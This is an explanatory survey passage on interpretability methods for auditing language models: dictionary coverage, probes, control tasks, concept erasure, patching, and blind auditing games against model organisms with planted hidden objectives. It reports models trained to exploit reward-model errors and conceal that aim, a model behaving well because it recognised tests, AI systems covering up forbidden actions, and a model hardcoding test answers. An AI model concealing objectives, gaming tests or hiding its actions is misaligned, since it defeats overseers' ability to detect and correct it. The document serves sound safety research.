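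The shared 30% gives only an unreliable estimate of coverage. Ecologists estimate a fish population by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method would put the number of features in the layer at about 131,072 / 0.3, or 437,000. But it assumes that all features are equally easy to find, and common features are much easier to find than rare ones, which makes the estimate too low. It also assumes that every latent matches something in the network. Comparisons with random dictionaries suggest that many may not, which would push the estimate up. Since nobody knows which error is larger, the overlap is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

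The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it lists. Leask and colleagues, also in 2025, moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others were finer versions of latents it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete set whose units cannot be broken down further.

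This resembles the problem with tiny XOR networks, where thousands of incompatible explanations passed the tests. If an auditor finds no flattery latent in a dictionary, that result partly reflects one training run. Auditors can guard against this by repeating the search in dictionaries with other seeds and widths, and trusting a finding more if it recurs.

### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) argues that this instability is compatible with a fixed list of true features, which it calls atoms. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a much larger set, and that the atoms' directions differ enough for the sum to be decoded. If atoms also occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely, the true list is the only one of its size that describes every activation with K or fewer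 entries. Any smaller list that still described every activation would sometimes need at least twice as many entries to do so.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be how often atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of every atom after the m most common ones. A good enough dictionary with m latents recovers atom i whenever

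pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The result requires training with a suitable number of active latents. It also requires data in which each atom is sometimes present without each of the others, though a related version allows for hierarchies like dogs and labradors.

The principle would explain why dictionaries partly agree. Each one finds the most common atoms and fills its remaining latents with mixtures that depend on the seed, the width and the data. But if the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows with the square root of m, so making the dictionary 100 times larger raises that number only about tenfold. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations. Even so, the theorem covers common features, and auditors usually worry more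 about rare ones.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. The main directions of variation in the same data, a standard alternative, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in hardly any.

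The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return in still larger dictionaries. To check, Peng and colleagues took three hierarchies (letters at the start of words, cities and biological species) and looked for the latent that best detected each category, as scored by F1, which combines the share of true cases that a latent catches with the share of its firings that are correct. Average scores at every level were highest in the two largest dictionary sizes. For words starting with "a", the score of the best latent fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too low a limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting.

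This appears to contradict Dorrell, who shows that "dog" and "labrador" latents can't coexist, but the training objectives differ. Dorrell's penalizes the total strength of active latents, so replacing two latents with one always lowers the penalty. The objective used by Peng and colleagues limits the number of active latents but adds no penalty within that limit, so merging the two brings no benefit when the dictionary has room to spare. If both results carry over to real language models, an auditor looking for broad concepts should prefer a large dictionary with a high limit on active latents and no penalty on strength.

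They may not carry over to language models, because a vector that summarises a whole text may be easier to divide into topics than the activation at a single token. Matching across dictionaries also shows only that there is something stable to find. That could be the structure of the text, which even networks with random weights partly preserve.

### Whether a complete list would be enough

All of these measurements assume that a complete list of features exists and would describe the network. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, doubts this. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, for which there is a lot of evidence, but doubts what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that networks represent *everything* this way and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. The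 plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depends on that claim.

One objection is that a system can know or pursue something without representing it anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and got better results on average, but those reasons may not be written down anywhere inside it. Bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes, presumably without representing that aim internally. Similarly, a reward model could favour flattery without having a direction for it. Separate small preferences for exclamation marks, the word "brilliant" and agreement in the first sentence might be enough to produce the effect.

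Smith's other main objection is about internal variables. Many programs use a counter to record how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential to the program, but it does not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network had something similar, a labeller reading the texts that activate it would probably see no pattern. A feature's meaning may also depend on which later parts of the network use it. Smith found latents in small Pythia models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

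A longer list could be a worse description. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large dictionary might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, which would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

The theory of atomic features partly answers this last point. Nine latents can replace the six only if the strengths of colour and shape always stay in the same proportion. If a red circle can be faintly or vividly red while remaining equally circular, the sum of the colour and shape directions changes direction with the strength of the red, so no single latent fits every case. This favours the six true features. But the answer depends on every activation being a sum of features, which Smith questions, so it does not help with tacit knowledge.

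The chess example may also matter less for language models than it seems to. Smith offers it mainly as proof that tacit computation is possible, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. A model that reasons through a problem in many written steps is a harder case, because the search could take place across the text instead of within a single pass through the network.

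Another reply is that a list can be useful without being complete. Neel Nanda's position, as summarised in Robert Wiblin's July 2025 interview with him, is that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Smith would largely agree, since the objections apply to guarantees and not to searches for examples of bad behaviour. But finding 90% of concepts 90% of the time gives an overall detection rate of 81%. If the auditor thought a feature was 50% likely to be present, a failed search at that rate leaves a 16% chance that it is.

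These objections seem strong enough to rule out the simplest version of the plan, in which an auditor reads the list, finds nothing dangerous and approves the model. They are weaker against claims about effects. If small preferences for exclamation marks and enthusiastic words add up to a preference for flattery, adding flattery to an answer will raise its score even if the network has no direction for flattery.

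### Two laboratories change direction

By the end of 2026, the two laboratories that had invested most visibly in dictionaries had both moved their main efforts elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose authors include Nanda, Smith and Josh Engels, one of the researchers who had studied dark matter. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable version of it in current models, and tries the simplest methods first. It no longer aims for a complete account of how a network works.

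Some researchers who pursued the more ambitious approach were disappointed by its progress, including their own. They write that the approximation error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts also compensate, which makes the results of experiments harder to interpret. And models now act over many steps, using tools and long chains of written reasoning, so there is much more complicated behavior to explain.

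The team also criticizes how it measured success. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. In hindsight, nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on a few latents to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge.

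Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes dictionaries as powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but recommends building a purpose-made set of examples when the target is already known. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask others to stop pursuing it. The advice on dictionaries fits the evidence on coverage, since a dictionary with 60% coverage can still turn up many surprises but is a poor basis for saying that a particular feature is absent.

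Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

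The reasons Lindsey puts first concern urgency more than the failures of dictionaries. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting activations becomes more important as reading the text becomes less reliable. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. That usually depends on what the model was thinking when it acted, which researchers can sometimes establish without knowing everything else it represents.

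## Ruling out one named representation

An auditor who already knows which feature matters can skip the dictionary and test for that feature directly. This avoids the problem of dictionary coverage, although a direct test can also miss a feature that is present. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the property and collect labelled examples.
2. Choose a positive control that is about as rare and as subtle.
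3. Train probes of increasing complexity to read the property from the activations.
4. Test the probes on new data.
5. Erase the property from the activations.
6. Check whether the network's output changes.

Probing tests whether the property is readable, and erasure tests whether the network uses it.

### Examples and a positive control

If the property is flattery, the auditor can take plain answers and rewrite each one to add praise, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Both versions answer the same prompt, so a probe can't separate them by topic. It could still separate them by length or exclamation marks, so it helps to add a third version with equally enthusiastic praise of something else, such as a book. All versions of an answer should go in the same set, either training or test. The test set should also include flattery from a different source, because a probe may learn the habits of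 one writer.

The positive control should be difficult enough for a fair comparison. Almost any probe can tell French from English, so success on that task is weak evidence that the probe would find flattery. Apologies might be a better control. If adding an apology reliably changes a reward model's score, the model must represent apologies in some form. The auditor can then check whether the same kind of probe finds them when given the same number of examples.

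Probes may not need many positive examples to be reliable. This is the main finding of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), which compares several kinds of probe when positive examples are scarce.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well because it has learned the property from the labels, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on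 the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control, so its accuracy reveals much less about the network. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, a popular way to limit probes, did not help reliably.

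Control tasks mainly guard against false discoveries, but they also help explain why a probe finds nothing. If a probe memorises random labels well but still can't detect flattery, it is less likely to have failed for lack of capacity.

The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reason to doubt this, because its probing method reached 74% on a control task even though the paper's other tests suggested that this probing method could learn little by itself. Activations usually preserve which word the network is reading, and a probe can look up a random label from that alone.

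Assigning random labels to words also makes little sense when the property belongs to a whole answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, to test how well the probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. An auditor could do the same with prompts, first giving all answers to a prompt the same random label, then shuffling the flattery labels among the answers to each prompt.

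Linear probes can recover a property even from a network with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through random networks and trained linear probes to recover them. Recovery was almost perfect once the networks were about 100 units wide. The two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a wide network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to make the numbers readable. An auditor should therefore also run the probes on an untrained copy of the network. If they do equally well there, the property is readable, but there is no evidence that training created a feature for it.

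### What a class of probes can use

A claim that a network's activations contain no information about flattery is almost always false. If the activations differ for every different text, a powerful enough probe could work out the text from them and then judge whether it is flattering, as a reader would. The auditor therefore has to make a narrower claim, that a particular class of probes cannot detect flattery in the activations.

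Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. For a class of probes V,

usable information = loss of the best constant guess − loss of the best probe in V

Here the loss is the average of −log(probability given to the right label). With equal numbers of flattering and plain answers, the best constant guess is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the best linear probe also has a loss of 0.69, the activations hold no linearly usable information about flattery, though a nonlinear probe might still find some information.

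Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message determines the original, but a reader without the key can't use what it contains. More generally, cryptographic theory implies that a network can have hidden properties that no feasible test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

The layers of a network can make information usable, much as decrypting the message does. A linear probe may therefore fail at one layer and succeed at a later one, or the reverse, so the auditor should test every layer. Nonlinear probes can also do better than linear ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned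 at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76. Without such reasoning, nonlinear probes offered little or no improvement. It seems sensible to start with linear probes and then try quadratic ones and small neural networks, with a control task for each.

### How much a failed probe rules out

The size of the test set limits any claim that a representation is absent. If a probe gets 50% of 10,000 balanced examples right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point, so the true accuracy could plausibly be about one point higher or lower. With 100 examples, the margin is about ten points.

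A probe that detects flattery perfectly in 2% of the examples and performs at chance on the rest has an accuracy of 51%. A result of 50% on 10,000 examples has a margin of error of about one point, so it can't rule out that the network has a clear representation of some rare kind of flattery. Testing each kind separately helps, but each then needs its own large test set.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied this problem with probes for demographic attributes such as gender. The probes were almost perfect when every sentence contained an explicit marker, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". With the same network, AUROC could drop to 0.70 in a realistic collection where about 70% of sentences had no marker, and to 0.55 in a set of 100 sentences with even fewer markers. In a sample that small, 0.55 is indistinguishable from guessing.

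They derive the smallest share of marked examples that a test can detect. With a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, their formula becomes

smallest detectable share ≈ 5.1 / (s√n)

where n is the number of test examples and s is the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in standard deviations within a group. For a subtle property with s = 1, the auditor could detect a signal present in 5% of 10,000 examples. With 100 examples, it would have to be present in about half of them. The formula is for an ideal probe, so a real one needs more data. Below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as "underpowered" and not the model as "unbiased". Few audits that find nothing include such a calculation, and it takes very little work.

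A probe can also miss a property because its input leaves out the directions that encode it. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to tell ten languages apart. Given the whole activation, they were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. When they were given only the main directions of variation, which held 98% of the variance, accuracy in the middle layers of several models fell to about 9%, where guessing would give 10%. The language was readable almost entirely from the discarded 2% of the variance. Compressing activations before probing is common and saves computation, but it can produce a convincing null result for a property that is easy to read from the full activations.

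### SAE probes and plain probes

A probe can take SAE latents as its input instead of the activation. If the latents correspond to real concepts, the probe might need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

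They used Gemma 2 9B and already-published dictionaries with up to a million latents. For each task, an SAE probe took the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these probes with a linear classifier on the activation and four other standard methods. To make the comparison fair, they simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on a validation set, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result.

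Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score when data was plentiful, and brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse on average than the linear classifier on the activation.

They often did worse on unfamiliar data too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on a similar latent to detect flattery could wrongly conclude that French answers contained none.

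Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result by letting SAE probes use every token of a text while plain probes used only the last one. SAE probes then outperformed plain probes on about 20% of the datasets, up from 2%. This fell to 9% when plain probes could also combine tokens.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction as Google DeepMind's team between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks. Dictionaries have done poorly in tests on known concepts. Peng and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because processing can make information more usable even when some of it is lost. But it is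 a reason to assume that a dictionary won't help with known concepts until tests show that it does.

One of the 113 tasks in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was telling AI-written text from human text. The best latents for this task included one for punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a period. They could have found this flaw with a plain probe, and later did, but the labelled latent pointed them to it first. A dictionary may therefore be most useful to an auditor with a named target for finding confounds in the examples.

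### Linear erasure

Once a probe can read flattery, the next question is whether the network uses it. The obvious test is to remove the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from each activation:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Removing the direction a probe reads is often not enough to remove the value it represents. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest example. A network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so that probe stops working, but a new one can read the second copy. If the network's output depends on the second copy, it will not change, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that y does not matter.

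Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. The auditor trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and trains a new probe on what remains, repeating until no linear probe does better than guessing.

Jiang compared removing one direction with removing the directions found by INLP, using small networks trained for simple tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was as accurate as the original, and on two of the three tasks the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy. Removing the INLP directions reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Removing only one direction would have wrongly suggested that the networks did not depend on the representation.

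INLP's weakness is that it removes a lot besides the target. *LEACE* (2023) reports an experiment on parts of speech in the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the activations, and probes could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions, after which linear probes could do no better than that guess.

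LEACE relies on the fact that if every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can have a lower average loss than a constant guess, and vice versa. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual ones. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If that average is the same for every class, the probe's output on it is also the same, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

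The method therefore makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It subtracts the overall mean and rescales the data so that the variance is equal in all directions. It then removes the directions in which the class averages differ and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, there is one such direction. In the (y, y) example, LEACE removes both copies in one step because the class averages differ in both.

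The guarantee is exact, but only for the distribution of examples used to calculate the averages, and it covers average loss, not every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes differently when their averages are equal. Suppose all plain answers score 0, nine out of ten flattering answers score 1, and the tenth scores −9. Both kinds average 0, but a flattering answer scores higher than a plain one 90% of the time. An auditor of a reward model should check how often flattering answers score higher, as well as the average difference.

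### A concept that linear erasure cannot touch

A small example shows what linear methods can miss. A layer has two neurons, each equal to 1 or −1, and the concept is their product:

| Activation | Concept |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

If all four activations are equally common, both classes have the same average, (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. The linear probe with the lowest loss gives every activation a probability of 50%. A straight line can still put three of the four points on the correct side, so a linear probe's accuracy can be better than chance even though its loss can't. A quadratic probe can multiply the two numbers and read the concept perfectly.

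The network can do this too. One more layer of ReLU neurons is enough to compute

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

which is 2 when the concept is 1, and −2 when it is −1. The concept then has an ordinary direction in the next layer, even though LEACE had certified the previous one.

This could easily happen in practice. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for answers about code and −1 for essays, and that x₂ is 1 for flattering answers about code but −1 for flattering essays. Across all answers, no linear probe can beat a constant guess, even though x₂ perfectly identifies flattery among answers about code. Auditors can guard against this by training separate probes for different kinds of prompt.

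Something similar may explain a result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. The average representations of men and women can be equal overall and still differ within each profession.

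The paper's partial remedy is concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to each layer in turn and passes the edited activations to the next. This would remove the product once the network represented it as a direction. Scrubbing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older, cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other things. A crude eraser can therefore make a network seem more dependent on a property than it is. Finding no effect even with a crude eraser is stronger evidence that the network doesn't need the property in linear form.

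No comparable method exists for nonlinear erasure. Researchers have built erasers that block one kind of nonlinear probe, but other kinds could still read the property. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every kind without ruining the activations is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Readable and used

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which erases a property and checks whether the network's output changes. The results often disagree with those of ordinary probes. *LEACE* repeated the original experiment on BERT and found that erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read them best in earlier layers. Jiang also found that the layer with the most accurate probe was not the one where removing the probe's direction did the most harm. An auditor who erases a property only at the layer where it is easiest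 to read may therefore miss the layer where erasing it affects the output most.

A network may still use a property even if erasing it doesn't change the network's behavior. In one of Jiang's training runs, INLP removed 23 directions, after which a new probe scored 51.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network still solved its task, which was to track the erased value. It may have kept the value in nonlinear form, as in the product example, or the information may have taken another route.

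Backup pathways create the same problem. Suppose that two parts of a reward model, A and B, both detect flattery, and that

score = max(A, B)

For a flattering answer, A and B are both 1. Disabling either one leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter, but disabling both lowers it to 0. In a large network, the auditor won't know which parts to disable together, and there are too many combinations to try.

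Patching can reveal some of these pathways. The auditor runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. Copying A from a plain answer into a flattering one has no effect here, because B is still 1. Copying A from the flattering answer into the plain one raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score were min(A, B), only the first patch would have an effect, so both are worth trying. Jiang found a similar contrast in the language model Mamba. Patching one layer's activation restored 97.5% of the difference between two inputs, although removing any single direction there had almost no effect.

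Patching can also make an unused representation look as if it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that copying part of an activation can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation is (a, b), where a is 1 for flattering answers and 0 for plain ones, b is 0 on every input, and the score equals b. The network represents flattery in a, but a doesn't affect the score. If the auditor patches along the diagonal direction, from a flattering answer into a plain one, the activation changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The score rises by 0.5 only because the patch gave b a value that never occurs naturally. Patching a alone would have had no effect.

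More flexible kinds of patching make this worse. Researchers often transform the activation with a learned map, usually a linear one, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform it back. They then check whether the network responds as a proposed algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted nonlinear maps, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations.

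The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. Pythia models with random weights can't do this, but a nonlinear map still matched them to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy, because the map itself supplied the algorithm.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one case, Sutter and colleagues failed to fit a simple algorithm with any of their maps, probably because the maps were too small. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map, and the same is true of probes. An auditor who reports that flattery is unreadable or unused should therefore state which probes and maps they tried, and how the same ones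 performed on a network with random weights.

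## Testing auditors on models with a planted objective

A positive control can show that a single probe works. An audit as a whole also needs one, to show that the same auditors using the same tools would probably have found something that was there. Researchers test this by training a model to have a secret, giving it to auditors who don't know the secret, and counting how often they discover it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

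### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model had learned reward models score highly, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. A language model then wrote documents that presented these errors as established facts, including a food blog post and a paper abstract that both cite a fictional Oxford study. After further training on these documents, the model to be audited could list the errors, but it exploited them barely more often than before.

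The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, using example answers followed by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The model also began to exploit the other five, although this training had not rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited errors that were first described to it in a prompt. In one test, it read several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favour code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. It tended to add a pointless code block, and it adopted such preferences more often when the articles attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. These results are good evidence that the model had learned one general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

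Finally, they trained the model to keep the objective secret, partly by rewarding it for resisting prompts designed to extract a confession.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Time to the key discovery | Result |
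|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 hours, one person | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 hours (31 person-hours) | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 hours (10 person-hours) | Succeeded |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | At least 14 hours (70 person-hours) | Failed |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text given to the teams. Team 1 ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active SAE latents. After checking almost 200 latents, the team found one that fired on descriptions of reward model errors. The texts that activated it included the invented documents.

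Team 2 catalogued strange behaviours first and found a similar latent later. Team 3 started the model's answers with words such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team would have searched the data for those terms next, but they had already found a document by searching for a fictional name that the document-writing model had reused.

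Team 4 had no data to search and identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Its access was still enough to solve the problem in principle, since anyone who asked the model about the Oxford study by name would get a description of it.

### What the SAE contributed

In the fastest win, the SAE may have served only as a search engine that used more compute than necessary. Marks and colleagues later used Team 1's sentence as a query for a small, unrelated text-search model, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match, even though the search model had no information about the network under audit.

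Other results favour the SAE. A relevant latent was active when the model exploited an error, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe, whereas searching the data for similar recipes usually failed. Relevant latents also fired on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Of the 83 latents active on more than 90% of these markers, two concerned reward model errors. But Marks and colleagues already knew the planted objective by then, and a blind auditor might not have noticed those two. They conclude that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to be confident that it does in practice.

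### What three successes can support

Three successes in three attempts sounds like a success rate of 100%, but it is weak evidence for a high one. If each team succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all three succeed is p³. At a true rate of 50%, this would happen one time in eight. The lowest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 5% level is given by

p³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.37

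The game therefore shows, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that such teams succeed more than about 37% of the time. Showing a rate above 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row.

Even 37% may be too high. The organisers planned only one team with SAEs, but split it in two after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up. With the planned two data-access teams, two successes out of two would support a rate of only 22%. All the teams also studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one.

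If an auditor thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden objective, and an audit that detects such objectives 37% of the time finds nothing, the auditor should still think a hidden objective is 39% likely. This is the same calculation used earlier for dictionary coverage.

### An open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited the errors held out of its training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

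Two methods that sometimes exposed the original model's objective almost always failed on the replication once it had learned to conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues had got revealing text from the original in 1.2% of samples by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a passage about the assistant.

Even an SAE trained on the original Llama model, without the invented documents, had a latent that fired on those documents and when the model with the planted objective exploited the invented errors by citing country populations for no reason, recommending films or urging users to vote. In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might have ignored it because of its usual label. The replication did not include an auditing game, so nobody knows whether a blind team would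 have connected the latent to the planted objective.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of test models by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then taught the models to conceal it, using either evasive answers to imitate or both evasive answers to imitate and confessions to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

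The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one other set of tools. It submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool set had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
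| Starting the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's text. SAEs helped in particular cases but gave little overall benefit on any type of model. On one set of models whose objectives were planted through documents, the agent recognised a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE. It recognised the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

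The type of training affected agents' success at least as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had weaker concealment training. Agents succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment training. On these hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

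*AuditBench* also describes a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the auditing agent doesn't benefit from it. Sometimes the agent doesn't use the tool, as with plain-text continuation, which it never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the output distracts the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases, the agent sees the evidence but doesn't understand what it means. One model hardcoded the answers to programming tests, and its SAE latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

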